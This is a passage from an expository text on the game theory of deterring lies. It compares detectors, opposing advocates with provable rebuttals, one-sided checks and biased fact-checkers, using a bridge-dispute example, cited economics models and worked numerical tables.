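The official in this model draws no conclusions from missing reports. A more suspicious official might notice that the haulier stops reporting when the bridge becomes unfit, and she could then learn something from his silence even without the residents.

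## Theory: whether detection and rebuttal replace or reinforce each other

Suppose both engineers testify again, and the clerk checks their statements. Without a clerk, a second engineer who could offer only his word did not help the judge. A clerk checking a single engineer could also fail to help, because the engineer offset the checks by lying more. But together, a clerk and an opposing engineer can end the lying at detection rates where neither would do so alone. This result comes from an original calculation using a small game, not from a published model, and can be checked by hand.

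### Two engineers and a clerk

The concrete is equally likely to be sound or weak, and both engineers know which. As in the first bridge example, each engineer either claims that his side is right or concedes, winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and a flagged liar loses the case and incurs the penalty c. If the engineers agree on an answer, the judge adopts it. If they contradict each other and the clerk flags neither, the judge picks each side with probability 1/2.

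The engineer who is right has no reason to concede, since his claim never draws a flag and conceding would give the case away. The engineer who is wrong gets 0 if he concedes. If he lies, he escapes the clerk with probability 1 − p and then wins half the time, but with probability p he pays c. Lying therefore pays only if

(1 − p)/2 > pc, which is the same as p < 1/(1 + 2c).

When the penalty equals the value of the case (c = 1), he stops lying once the clerk catches a third of lies.

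Favoring one side instead of tossing a coin would not raise the highest detection rate at which the judge can be deceived. Let q be the probability that she finds for the contractor after an unresolved contradiction. The contractor's engineer is willing to lie only if (1 − p)q is at least pc, and the owner's engineer only if (1 − p)(1 − q) is at least pc. For both to lie, even occasionally, both conditions must hold. Adding them gives 1 − p ≥ 2pc, where q cancels because raising one engineer's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. This inequality fails when p is above 1/(1 + 2c), so the two engineers cannot both be lying above that rate.

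There is also no equilibrium above that detection rate in which only one engineer lies. If only the contractor's engineer lied, every unresolved contradiction would come from his lie, so the judge would always rule against him. He would risk the penalty with no chance of gaining from it. No equilibrium above that rate therefore has any lying. Below it, whichever engineer is wrong always lies, and the error rate is (1 − p)/2.

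### What the opponent's word adds

Suppose that only the contractor's engineer testifies. The clerk flags some false claims of "sound" and no true ones, so the judge, who began at even odds, believes any unflagged claim. An undetected lie therefore always wins, and the engineer is honest only when p is at least 1/(1 + c), which is one half if c = 1.

| Detection rate (c = 1) | Value of a lie, one engineer | Error rate, one engineer | Value of a lie, two engineers | Error rate, two engineers |
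|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to +1.00 | 50% | +0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 | +0.60 | 40% | +0.20 | 40% |
| 0.4 | +0.20 | 30% | −0.10 | 0% |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0% | −0.40 | 0% |

At a detection rate of 0.2, adding a second engineer makes no difference. An undetected lie succeeds half as often, but there are twice as many lies, because one of the two engineers is wrong in every case. At 0.6, the clerk alone deters a lone engineer from lying, so the opponent is unnecessary. At 0.4, the two are strong complements: the clerk alone cuts the error rate by 20 points and the opponent alone by none, but together they cut it by 50. The opponent proves nothing, but his contradiction halves the expected gain from an undetected lie, so the risk of being flagged outweighs it.

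This happens only at detection rates between 1/(1 + 2c) and 1/(1 + c). The range is widest when c is about 0.7, where it covers 17 percentage points. If the penalty is ten times the value of the case (c = 10), the range runs from 4.8% to 9.1%.

Even odds also make the clerk look more effective on his own than he would with a sceptical judge. Suppose she begins with a 0.3 chance that the concrete is sound, the detection rate is 0.2 and c is 1. As before, either safeguard alone leaves her error rate at 30%, but both together reduce it to 24%. The owner's engineer now lies whenever the concrete is sound, and the clerk catches a fifth of those lies. Each of those flags corrects a wrong verdict, whereas a flag on the contractor's engineer only confirms what she already suspected. The detection rate that ends all lying by the two engineers is still one third, because her initial belief does not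 enter the two conditions above.

### An opponent who can sometimes prove it

Suppose the opponent can also prove a lie with probability r, independently of the clerk. A lie goes unexposed only if both miss it, so the probability of exposure is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). An exposed liar loses c once, even if both catch the lie. The earlier condition still holds with this probability in place of p, so lying stops when the probability of exposure reaches 1/(1 + 2c).

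If p and r are both 0.2, the probability of exposure is 0.2 with either safeguard alone and 0.36 with both. Whether the safeguards replace or reinforce each other depends on the penalty, as in the first bridge example.

| Penalty | Neither | Detector only | Provable rebuttal only | Both | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 32% | Substitutes |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 0% | Complements |
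| 3 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Substitutes |

The two safeguards are complements only when the penalty is between about 0.89 and 2. Below that range, the engineer in the wrong lies even when both safeguards are in place, and above it, either safeguard alone deters him. If the penalty stays at 1 and the safeguards are equally strong, they are complements only when each catches between 18.4% and 33.3% of lies.

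Detection and rebuttal don't necessarily reinforce each other, even when it takes both to deter a lie. Suppose the penalty is only 0.2 and each safeguard catches 60% of lies. The engineer lies when facing either safeguard alone but not when facing both. Each safeguard alone removes 30 points of error, but together they remove 50, less than the sum of 60.

The jump to complete honesty also depends on every engineer facing the same penalty. Suppose penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the judge still tosses a coin after an unresolved contradiction. With p and r at 0.2, all engineers lie when there is one safeguard, but only 44% lie when there are both. The error rate falls from 40% to 14%, so the safeguards remain complements. If penalties are spread evenly between 0 and 4, half the engineers are honest when there is one safeguard. The error rate is 20% with either safeguard and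 7% with both, so the safeguards are substitutes.

### When both safeguards miss the same lies

The clerk and the owner's engineer might both depend on the surviving records. If they catch exactly the same fifth of lies, the probability that a lie is exposed is still 0.2 with both. The error rate stays at 40% whether the penalty is 0 or 1, so the second safeguard does not reduce errors.

A modest overlap between the lies the clerk catches and those the opponent can prove is enough to undo deterrence. With a penalty of 1, the two together ended all lying. When their failures are independent, the opponent can prove a fifth of the lies that the clerk catches. If he can prove more than a third of them, but still only a fifth of all lies, the share of lies exposed by either falls below the 33.3% needed to deter lying. Lying then resumes, and the error rate jumps from zero to about 33%.

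The result is worse still if the contractor's engineer knows which lies are safe. Suppose the clerk and the owner's engineer fail independently, but the contractor's engineer knows what is missing from the file and what the owner's engineer kept. He lies in the 64% of cases where nobody can expose him and concedes in the rest. The judge errs in half of those cases, or 32% of the total, and no penalty changes this because he is never caught. With a single safeguard the same reasoning gives 40%, so the two safeguards are substitutes at every penalty. Deterrence requires both a high enough average rate of exposure and a liar who is unsure whether he will be exposed.

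### Costlier lies and more reputable opponents

Another reason lying stops completely in this game is that there is only one possible lie, and its penalty is fixed. In Vaccari's model, where the penalty increases with the size of the lie, some lying survives in every equilibrium he considers plausible.

*A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) uses that model to examine when a judge gains from adding a second, opposed sender. The second sender restrains the first but adds his own distortions. The comparison is difficult because both arrangements have many equilibria. A judge who is sceptical enough can get nearly the whole truth from one sender, and adding a second would then only leave the judge worse off.

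To compare one sender with two, Sanesi and Vaccari apply the same rule about the judge's beliefs to both arrangements. Roughly, a report that a sender uses in many situations must not persuade her much more than neighbouring reports do. With one sender, this leaves only the least informative equilibrium, in which he makes the same exaggerated claim across a range of bad and good cases. With two, it leaves the equilibrium in which they lie unpredictably. Under this rule, the judge always gains from adding a second sender who is the mirror image of the first. She also gains if the second sender's cost of lying is high enough, because he then distorts little but still restrains the first. Sanesi and Vaccari conclude that "plurality and accountability are complements", although a reader who rejects their rule about beliefs need not accept their ranking of the two arrangements.

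The small game has a counterpart to the result about high costs. If the two engineers face different penalties, adding their conditions shows that lying stops when p reaches 1/(1 + the sum of the penalties). If the contractor's engineer faces a penalty of only 0.2 and testifies alone, he lies unless the clerk catches at least 83% of lies. Against an opponent with a penalty of 1.8, he becomes honest once the clerk catches 33%. When a contradiction is unresolved, the judge can side with the engineer who had more to lose, so the other has little to gain from lying.

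### Advocates who can conceal but not lie

Economists also use "complements" and "substitutes" to describe how one person's conduct affects another's. In this sense, two engineers' disclosures are complements if each engineer reveals more when the other does. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) find that disclosures are complements when concealment is costly and substitutes when disclosure is costly.

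In a version of the bridge example, each engineer may have run a test. He can show the judge the result or pretend that he never ran a test, but he cannot forge a result. The two results are independent given the true state of the concrete. The contractor's engineer has a payoff that rises linearly with the judge's estimate of the chance that the concrete is sound. He shows results above some threshold and hides the others. At the threshold he is indifferent between showing and hiding, so anything that makes one option more attractive relative to the other moves the threshold.

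A theorem in *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) links the engineers. If two people disagree, each expects new evidence to bring the other's belief closer to his own, and better evidence to bring it closer still. Suppose the contractor's engineer privately puts the chance that the concrete is sound at 0.3, the judge puts it at 0.5, and a further test gives the right answer 80% of the time. The judge will move to 0.8 if the test indicates sound concrete and to 0.2 if it indicates weak concrete. The engineer gives the favorable result a probability of only 0.38, so he expects the judge's estimate to average about 0.43. If the test were infallible, he would expect it to average 0.3, his own estimate.

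Suppose first that an engineer who hides a bad result faces a penalty, such as guilt or punishment if someone finds out later. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which the American road safety regulator fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Let the penalty be 0.2, and suppose the judge estimates soundness at 0.5 if the engineer is silent. If his result indicates soundness of 0.3, he gets 0.3 by showing it and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by hiding it, so 0.3 is the threshold between showing and hiding.

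Now the owner's engineer brings evidence as good as the 80% test. If the contractor's engineer shows his result, he and the judge agree on an estimate of 0.3, and both expect it to stay there on average after the new evidence. If he hides the result, he expects the new evidence to lower her estimate from 0.5 to about 0.43 on average, which leaves him with 0.23 after the cost of hiding. He was previously indifferent between showing and hiding the result, but now he shows it. The more either engineer reveals, the more reason the other has to reveal his own results.

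If disclosure is what costs 0.2, because lawyers must sort the documents or a competitor may learn from them, the engineer at the threshold has a better result, say one that puts soundness at 0.7. Showing it brings him 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, which is also the judge's estimate if he stays silent. This time he thinks that estimate is too low, and he expects the other engineer's evidence to raise it to about 0.57, so he hides the result and avoids the cost.

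When neither disclosure nor silence has a cost, the engineer at the threshold and the judge hold the same belief after silence. The engineer then expects no drift in the judge's belief, and the second engineer does not affect what he discloses. In all cases, the second engineer matters only through the information he provides, whichever verdict he wants, so an opponent can discourage disclosure just as an ally can.

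### How an added opponent can harm the judge

In this model, the judge always gains from a second engineer if there is a cost of concealment or no cost at all. If there is a cost of disclosure, she gains the second engineer's evidence but loses some of the first's, and the loss can outweigh the gain.

In an example from Kartik and colleagues, the chance of soundness starts at 0.5, and each engineer has a result 80% of the time. A result moves that chance to 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1, and showing it costs the engineer 0.36. When only the contractor's engineer takes part, he shows both favorable results, 0.7 and 1. He shows a 0.7 because doing so is worth 0.34 to him (0.7 minus 0.36), while if he stayed silent the judge would put the chance of soundness at 0.31. When the owner's engineer also takes part, hiding a 0.7 is worth more than 0.34, so each engineer shows only a result that proves his side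 right. The judge's loss, measured as the average squared distance between her estimate and the truth, rises from 0.1864 to 0.19.

That difference is small on this measure, but it can matter more for a verdict. If the judge picks the likelier answer while the engineers still care about her estimate, the same disclosures imply an error rate of 26.8% with one engineer and 38% with two. With two, she loses all the evidence that was informative but not conclusive. In 76% of cases neither engineer shows anything, and she is back at even odds.

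Raising the cost of disclosure can even help her. If the cost rises to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the owner's engineer never discloses. The contractor's engineer then behaves as though he were alone, and her loss returns to 0.1864.

Unlike the advocates in the theorem, the two engineers in the small game can lie. They also know the same facts, whereas the theorem requires separate sources of information. Kartik and colleagues examine the opposite extreme, in which both engineers see the same result if they see one at all, and neither disclosing nor hiding it has a cost. Each of two opposed engineers then discloses less than he would alone. If both are silent, the judge must consider that the owner's engineer may be hiding something good for the contractor. Silence therefore hurts the contractor's case less, so the contractor's engineer hides more. The engineers in the game also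 care about winning a verdict, so a change in the judge's belief benefits them only if it changes her decision. Payoffs that are not proportional to her belief can weaken or reverse the results on costs.

They also ask a different question, which is whether one sender's openness encourages the other's. The question about safeguards in the game is whether a detector and a rebuttal together reduce errors by more than the sum of their separate effects. The closest connection is the cost of concealment, which can represent the chance of discovery multiplied by the punishment. Only the difference between the costs of disclosure and concealment matters in the model. A detector that makes concealment cost more than disclosure can therefore ensure that adding an opponent helps, when it might otherwise have done harm.

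The 2020 paper by Kartik and colleagues also considers a case closer to lying, in which a sender can falsify his report at a cost. Suppose the engineer who puts soundness at 0.3 could make the judge believe 0.5 by lying, a gain of 0.2. If she will also see the 80% test, he expects to gain only 0.13, because the test will undo part of the deception. A lie that costs him 0.15 is therefore worth telling only if the judge won't see the test. Any good source of outside evidence reduces the temptation to lie in this way, and the paper notes that this source can be another sender, even an opposed one. An earlier version, *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019), accordingly groups costly falsification with costly concealment as cases where senders encourage each other to reveal more.

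### An opponent who runs the detector

The opponent's strength is fixed in the game. In practice, he has to look for proof, and he may look less hard if something else can discredit the other side. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model this choice in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, where the opponent also operates the detector.

A plaintiff and a defendant each decide how much effort to spend on finding evidence, which they can withhold but not forge. There is always one suggestive item, and sometimes a second that settles the case. A plaintiff who shows only the first may be hiding the second. The defendant can respond by producing the second item or, if he hasn't found it, by cross-examining the plaintiff. Like the clerk, cross-examination misses some dishonest plaintiffs, but it also discredits some honest ones. There is no penalty for withholding evidence.

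The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail cross-examination as often as possible, so he makes his questions harsher until a failure only just persuades the arbitrator to rule against the plaintiff. At that point, the arbitrator's error rate is the same whether she follows the result of the cross-examination or ignores it. Following it replaces some mistakes that favor the plaintiff with equally many that favor the defendant.

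Cross-examination does harm by making both sides search less for evidence. The defendant searches less because he can rely on cross-examination instead, and the plaintiff searches less because evidence wins the case less often. In one numerical illustration, the plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence falls from 85.6% to 79.4% and the defendant's from 50.3% to 30.8%. Cross-examination discredits 84.9% of the plaintiffs who hid the second item, but also 44% of those who had nothing to hide. These figures imply that the arbitrator errs in 23.2% of cases without cross-examination and 26.3% with it. Adding cross-examination therefore makes her worse off, which is a stronger result than substitution.

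Fluet and Lanzi find that letting the plaintiff's own lawyer question him again after cross-examination is a partial remedy. This rescues more honest plaintiffs than dishonest ones, so for any given amount of evidence the arbitrator errs less than she would without questioning. The plaintiff still has less reason to search for evidence than he would without cross-examination, and the overall effect can be positive or negative.

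A similar loss of effort could undo the deterrence in the small game. With a penalty of 1 and a detection rate of 0.2, an engineer stays honest only if his opponent can prove at least one in six of his lies. If the clerk's presence leads the opponent to keep fewer records, and r falls from 0.2 to 0.15, the engineer starts lying again and the error rate rises from zero to 34%. The opponent has some reason to keep fewer records, because he never needs the proof as long as the engineer is honest.

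## Theory: a detector applied to only one advocate

So far the clerk has checked both engineers equally well. Suppose instead that the surviving records cover only the contractor's side of the work, so he can catch the contractor's engineer in a lie but never the owner's. The detector is then *one-sided*. Fact-checkers can create the same situation by choosing whom to examine. Louis-Sidois (2025) found in *Both Judge and Party?* that the political content of six French fact-checkers reflected the slant of their parent media outlets, and that the fact-checkers were less likely to check people and organisations on their own side.

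In the small game with a detection rate of 0.4 and a penalty equal to the value of the case (c = 1), checking one engineer does not make him more honest, and he lies whenever he is in the wrong. The other engineer's lies never win, even though no detector is applied to them.

### How a check can favor the engineer who faces it

The concrete is again equally likely to be sound or weak. Suppose both engineers always claim that their own side is right. Over 100 cases, the contractor's engineer tells the truth in 50 and lies in 50. The clerk flags 20 of the lies and misses 30. That leaves the judge with 80 unresolved contradictions, and the concrete is sound in 50 of them, or 62.5%. She believes the contractor's engineer in these cases because the clerk checked his claim without flagging it and never checked his opponent's.

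His lies now win whenever the clerk misses them. A lie is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to him, so he always lies when he is wrong. The judge errs in 30 cases out of 100, and the owner was right in all 30.

When the concrete is sound, the owner's engineer can't win by lying, but he can't be caught either, so he does equally well by lying or conceding. He could lie at any rate of 60% or more. If he lied less often, most unresolved contradictions would come from weak concrete, so the judge would start to believe him, and he would then want to lie every time.

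If the clerk checks both engineers, the judge goes back to tossing a coin. An undetected lie then wins only half the time, so both engineers again concede when they are wrong. The contractor's engineer becomes honest because the clerk started checking the other engineer, whose lies had never won a case.

| Detection rate (c = 1) | Error rate, nobody checked | Error rate, only the contractor's engineer checked | Error rate, both checked |
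|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

When only the contractor's engineer is checked, the error rates are the same as when he testified alone. An opposing engineer who has no proof and faces no checks adds nothing, and above a detection rate of 0.5 he isn't needed. At a detection rate of 0.2, there are 40 errors in 100 cases whether the clerk checks one engineer or both. The owner bears all 40 if the clerk checks only one, and each side bears 20 if he checks both.

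The second check can be weaker than the first. If the clerk catches 40% of the lies told by the contractor's engineer, that engineer stops lying once he expects to win no more than two-thirds of unresolved contradictions (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4). The judge must then give the owner's engineer the other third, which gives him a reason to lie too. Catching 25% of his lies is enough to keep him honest, because his expected gain of 0.75 × 1/3 then equals his expected penalty of 0.25. If the clerk catches fewer, the error rate remains at 30%.

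This resembles Sanesi and Vaccari's finding that a second sender helps if lying costs him enough. In their model, the cost needed depends on how much the first sender would reveal on his own.

### Who would volunteer for checks

At a detection rate of 0.4, the one-sided detector raises the contractor's share of wins from 50% to 80%. His engineer's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6, even after penalties, while the average payoff of the owner's engineer falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

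Suppose each engineer could choose whether to accept checks before anyone had tested the concrete. Accepting would raise his payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 if his opponent refused, and from 0.2 to 0.5 if his opponent accepted. Both would therefore accept and be honest. At a detection rate of 0.2, both would also accept, but they would keep lying and being penalized. Each would get an average payoff of 0.4, instead of the 0.5 he would have had if neither had accepted.

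This advantage depends heavily on the judge starting at even odds, because any slight difference in credibility decides every contradiction when nothing else separates the two sides. If the clerk caught only one in a hundred of the lies told by the contractor's engineer, the contractor would win 99.5% of cases, while the error rate would fall by half a percentage point. A real judge who noticed that the clerk caught almost nothing would probably give his silence little weight, and she would usually have other reasons to favor one side.

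### Whom to check when the judge already leans one way

Suppose the judge initially believes there is a 70% chance that the concrete is sound. Without a clerk, she finds for the contractor whenever the engineers contradict each other, and she errs 30% of the time. The clerk can check one engineer, either one, and catches 40% of that engineer's lies.

| Whom the clerk checks | Error rate, no penalty | Error rate, penalty of 1 |
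|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 30% |
| Owner's engineer | 30% | 30% |
| Contractor's engineer | 18% | 18% |
| Both | 18% | 0% |

When there is no penalty, checking the owner's engineer doesn't change any verdicts. The clerk exposes lies told when the concrete is sound, but the judge was going to find for the contractor in those cases anyway. She also still finds for the contractor when a claim of "weak" is unflagged, because such claims are more likely to be false than true. In 100 cases, up to 42 of them are lies and 30 are true. If the clerk checks the contractor's engineer instead, he exposes 12 of the 30 lies told about weak concrete, and each flag corrects a verdict that would have been wrong. Checking both engineers does no better than checking only the contractor's.

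The clerk should therefore check the advocate whom the judge is inclined to believe. Checking the owner's engineer helps only if the check catches more than 57.1% of his lies, the same threshold as for a lone advocate whose side starts with a 0.3 chance of being right. Even if it caught 80% of them, the judge would be wrong in 14% of cases, compared with 6% for an equally good check on the contractor's engineer.

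With a penalty of 1, checking the owner's engineer makes him more honest without making the verdicts more accurate. In the 70 cases with sound concrete, he lies 50 times and concedes 20 times. The clerk flags 20 of the lies, which leaves 30 undetected lies alongside 30 true claims of "weak". When the engineers disagree and the clerk flags no lie, each is now equally likely to be right, and the judge finds for the owner two-thirds of the time. A lie then gains the owner's engineer nothing on average (0.6 × 2/3 − 0.4 = 0), so he is willing to lie in some cases and concede in others.

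Without the check, the judge would never have found for the owner when the engineers disagreed. With it, the owner wins 40 of every 100 cases, but he should have lost 20 of those. The contractor wins another 10 cases in which the concrete is weak, so the judge makes 30 errors, as many as before. The contractor's engineer is free to lie throughout, and does so whenever the concrete is weak.

A check therefore helps an advocate whom the judge would otherwise disbelieve and hurts one she would otherwise believe. With no penalty, checking the contractor's engineer reduces the contractor's share of wins from 100% to 88%.

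### A one-sided detector and an opponent with proof

So far, the unchecked engineer has been free to lie because nobody could expose him. If the odds are even again, the penalty is again 1, and each engineer can prove 20% of the other's lies, then without a clerk both always lie when they are wrong, and the error rate is 40%.

If the clerk catches 20% of lies by the contractor's engineer only, independently of the opponent's proof, those lies have a 36% chance of exposure, while lies by the owner's engineer still have a 20% chance. If both engineers kept lying every time, the judge would believe the contractor's engineer whenever neither was exposed. The owner's engineer would then risk a penalty with no chance of winning, so he would rather concede. But if he always conceded when the concrete was sound, the engineers would contradict each other only when it was weak, and the judge would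 have to believe the owner's engineer.

The result lies between these two. The owner's engineer lies in 80% of the cases where he is wrong, and the judge resolves 75% of the remaining contradictions in the contractor's favor. The contractor's engineer still lies every time he is wrong, since a lie is worth 0.64 × 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.12 to him. The error rate falls from 40% to 32%. The detector therefore makes the owner's engineer, whom it doesn't cover, somewhat more honest, but doesn't change how often the contractor's engineer lies.

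If the clerk catches at least 28.6% of the lies told by the contractor's engineer, neither engineer lies, even though the clerk never checks the owner's engineer. Without proof on either side, the clerk would have to catch half of the lies.

With neither a detector nor provable rebuttal, the error rate is 50%. A one-sided detector alone, with a detection rate of 0.4, lowers it to 30%, and provable rebuttal alone, with r = 0.2, lowers it to 40%. Using both lowers it to zero. This 50-point reduction is larger than the sum of the two separate reductions, which is 30 points, so a one-sided detector and rebuttal can also be complements.

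### Dividing a limited amount of checking

The clerk may have so little time that he has to choose whom to check. Suppose there is no proof, the penalty is 1, and he can catch either 30% of each engineer's lies or 60% of one engineer's. If he divides his time, both engineers still lie and the judge errs in 35% of cases. If he spends it all on one engineer, that engineer becomes honest and the judge never errs.

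Concentrating on one engineer works better in the small game at any penalty. Deterring one engineer requires a detection rate of 1/(1 + c), while deterring both requires 1/(1 + 2c) for each, which is a larger total. This assumes that extra time always catches proportionally more lies. If missing records mean that the clerk can never catch more than 40% of anyone's lies, extra time on one engineer is useless past that limit, and the clerk has to check both.

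Andreottola and Louis-Sidois study how a fact-checker chooses whom to check in a political contest. They assume that a check never misses a lie, and ask what one can infer about the fact-checker's motives from his record.

### Why a neutral checker finds equal shares of lies

Two politicians, L and R, each want to present a fact that supports them. Sometimes only L has one, sometimes only R, and sometimes both. A politician who has none can admit it, which loses her the election, or make one up. If both make a claim, the checker examines one and announces whether it is true. Winning the election is worth 1. A politician caught lying loses the election and suffers shame, which corresponds to the penalty c.

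Voters want to elect a politician with a true fact, but a random shift in popularity also affects their choice. When the checker has confirmed one politician's fact, the other politician's chance of winning is half the probability voters assign to her fact being true. If that probability is 0.5, she wins a quarter of the time.

A neutral checker in this model wants only to catch lies, no matter whose they are. If he expected more lies from R and always checked her, she would stop lying because any lie would be exposed. L would then lie freely, so the checker would do better to check L. If he always checked L, the reverse would happen. His choice is stable only if he is equally likely to find a lie on either side. R's facts and L's facts must therefore be false equally often, even if one advocate lacks a true fact more often than the other.

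In one of the paper's numerical cases, only L has a fact in 40% of contests, only R has one in 30%, and both have one in the remaining 30%. R therefore lacks a fact in 40% of contests and L in 30%, so for the two to tell the same number of lies, R must lie in a smaller proportion of the contests where she lacks a fact.

At a shame cost of 0.1, L lies in all 30 of her contests and R in 30 of her 40. Both politicians present a fact in 90 contests, and each side's fact is false in a third of them. The checker keeps R lying at this rate by checking her 71.4% of the time. Her expected shame from lying (0.714 × 0.1) then equals her expected gain (0.286 × 0.25), so she is willing either to lie or to concede. The checker checks L only 28.6% of the time, so she expects a net gain of 0.15 from lying and never concedes.

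A shame cost of 0.3 restrains both advocates. L lies in two-thirds of the contests where she lacks a fact and R in half, which comes to 20 lies each. When both present a fact, each fact has a 2/7 (28.6%) chance of being false, and the checker divides his checks equally. As the shame cost rises, checking changes from unequal to equal at 0.25, and lying stops at 0.5.

Unequal access to true facts can therefore explain why a neutral checker examines one politician more often, but not why he finds a higher share of her claims false. A difference in how much exposure hurts the two politicians cannot explain the higher share either, as long as exposure hurts both, because the checker's comparison does not include that harm.

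The result depends partly on when the checker acts. In the main model, at least one politician always has a true fact, so if only one presents a fact, it must be true and the checker does nothing. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois also consider politicians who find facts independently, so that sometimes neither has one. A politician who lies is then certain to be exposed if her opponent has nothing to present. If L has a fact 70% of the time and R 60%, the same overall frequencies as before, complete honesty becomes possible at a shame cost of about 0.24 instead of 0.5.

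### Checkers who take sides

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, checked Republicans more than Democrats and rated a larger share of Republicans' statements false. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois built the model to interpret this record. A neutral checker would not produce it, so they examine two kinds of bias.

A mildly biased checker wants to catch lies by both politicians but values catching one of them more. Suppose catching L in a lie is worth 1.2 to him and catching R is worth 1. He divides his attention only if L's claimed facts are false less often than R's, since otherwise he would always check L. His bias against L therefore leaves L with the better record. At a shame cost of 0.1, he still checks R more often, because he can restrain only R, while L lies whenever she lacks a fact.

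A strongly biased checker wants to expose R's lies and confirm L's true facts. If exposing a lie by R is worth 1 to him and confirming a true fact from L is worth about 0.545, he produces the same record as the mildly biased checker who prefers to catch L. Both check R 69.4% of the time and find 37.5% of R's facts false, against 31.3% of L's. Someone who saw only these figures could not tell whether the checker was trying to expose L or help her.

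In the PolitiFact case, L stands for the Democrats and R for the Republicans. PolitiFact's record fits either a strong bias in favor of Democrats or a mild eagerness to catch them. The mild eagerness might arise if a left-leaning readership met Democrats' false claims more often, but it fits the record only if Republicans also lack true facts more often than Democrats do. The strong bias doesn't require that condition. A strong bias in favor of Republicans cannot produce the record. The model does not establish which of the possible explanations, if any, is correct.

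If the checker values confirming L's facts highly enough, he checks only her. In the numerical case, R's fact would be false 57.1% of the time when both presented one, so checking R would earn the checker 0.571 on average. Once confirming a fact from L is worth at least that much to him, he has no reason to check R. L would certainly be exposed if she lied, so she is always honest. R lies whenever she lacks a fact, but the checker never checks her, so the published record contains only true statements by L.

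The following table compares the checkers at a shame cost of 0.1. The shares of false facts cover only contests in which both politicians present a fact. The last column, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives the probability that voters elect a politician who has no true fact.

| Checker | Checks on R | L lies when she lacks a fact | R lies when she lacks a fact | L's facts false | R's facts false | Winner has no true fact |
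|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 100% | 30% | 40% | 34.5% |
| Neutral | 71.4% | 100% | 75% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Mildly prefers to catch L | 69.4% | 100% | 90% | 31.3% | 37.5% | 7.7% |
| Checks only L | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 57.1% | 8.6% |
| Best for voters | 83.3% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 6.3% |

A politician in this model either admits that she lacks a fact or invents one. Real politicians can also become vaguer. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) found in *Fact-Checking Politicians* that fact-checked politicians tended to replace incorrect statements with silence or unverifiable statements.

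### The rule that serves voters best

Voters do best when the checker examines R just often enough to keep her completely honest and uses the remaining checks on L. If voters know that R never lies, they believe her unchecked facts, so an unchecked lie would win half the time. To deter it, the checker must examine R with a probability of at least 1/(1 + 2c), where c is the shame cost. That is 83.3% when c is 0.1 and 62.5% when c is 0.3. The same expression gives the detection rate that ended all lying by the two engineers, because a liar in that game also wins half the time when nobody exposes her.

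R is the better target because she lacks a true fact more often than L, so keeping her honest prevents more lies. When the shame cost is 0.1, voters elect a politician with no true fact 6.3% of the time if the checker keeps R honest, and 7.1% of the time if it keeps L honest instead. Checking R more than is needed to stop her lying would be wasteful, because L still lies.

A neutral checker won't follow this rule, because it requires him to spend most of his effort on R, who never lies, while L's facts are false half the time. The judge in Sadakane and Tam's model similarly had no reason to pay for inspections if everyone was honest. A checker could follow the rule if he committed to it in advance, and he would come close to it if he cared far more about catching R than about catching L. Bias can therefore help voters, provided it works against the politician who more often lacks facts.

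The conflict between neutrality and the voters' interest disappears when the shame cost of exposure is high enough, about 0.354 in the numerical case. At 0.4, for example, every division that gives R between 44.4% and 55.6% of the checks serves voters equally well, including the neutral checker's equal division. Within that range, shifting checks from one politician to the other makes the first lie more and the second lie less, and the two effects cancel.

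### Why a check that never misses gives different results

In the small game, a check on one engineer could leave him lying every time, whereas the politician whom the checker always examines never lies. They behave differently mainly because the checks differ in reliability. A politician who is certain to be exposed has no reason to lie, even if exposure brings him very little shame. An engineer who escapes detection 60% of the time may find the risk worthwhile, and each escape makes him more credible because the judge can see that the clerk found nothing.

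Suppose the checker always examined R but caught only 40% of her lies. If voters trusted her, a lie he missed would win at least half the time. At a shame cost of 0.3, her expected gain from lying would be at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and her expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so no amount of checking by the same method would keep her honest.

An infallible check also gives voters more information than a flag gives the judge. At least one politician has a true fact, so a single check always identifies someone who does. It either confirms the checked fact or exposes it as false, which proves that the other politician's fact is true. Voters can still make a mistake after a successful check, but only because the random shift in popularity may lead them to take a chance on the politician whose fact was not checked.

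In the bridge dispute, exactly one engineer is right and the judge has no other reason to favor either. One infallible check would settle the case, whichever engineer the clerk chose to check. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois similarly find that when at most one politician can have a true fact, complete honesty is an equilibrium whatever the shame cost, because a check on either side of a contradiction shows who is telling the truth.

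The possibility that both politicians have true facts also explains why the unchecked one keeps lying in the paper's main model. When the checker examines only L and confirms her fact, R's may still be true. With the probabilities above, voters put the chance at 43%, so R wins 21% of the contests in which she lies. The owner's engineer can't benefit in this way, because once the contractor's engineer is honest, his claim that the concrete is sound proves the owner's engineer wrong.

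## Laboratory experiments with people

Rentschler and Samad (2026), in *Reducing misinformation on social media*, tested two safeguards against false messages: competition between two sources and a partial check. Their laboratory experiment compared neither safeguard, each alone, and both together, as is needed to tell whether the two are substitutes or complements. Both together removed fewer false messages than the sum of their separate effects, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Also, the people who supplied the messages could not lie, because they did not know the truth.

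### Competition and checking in one experiment

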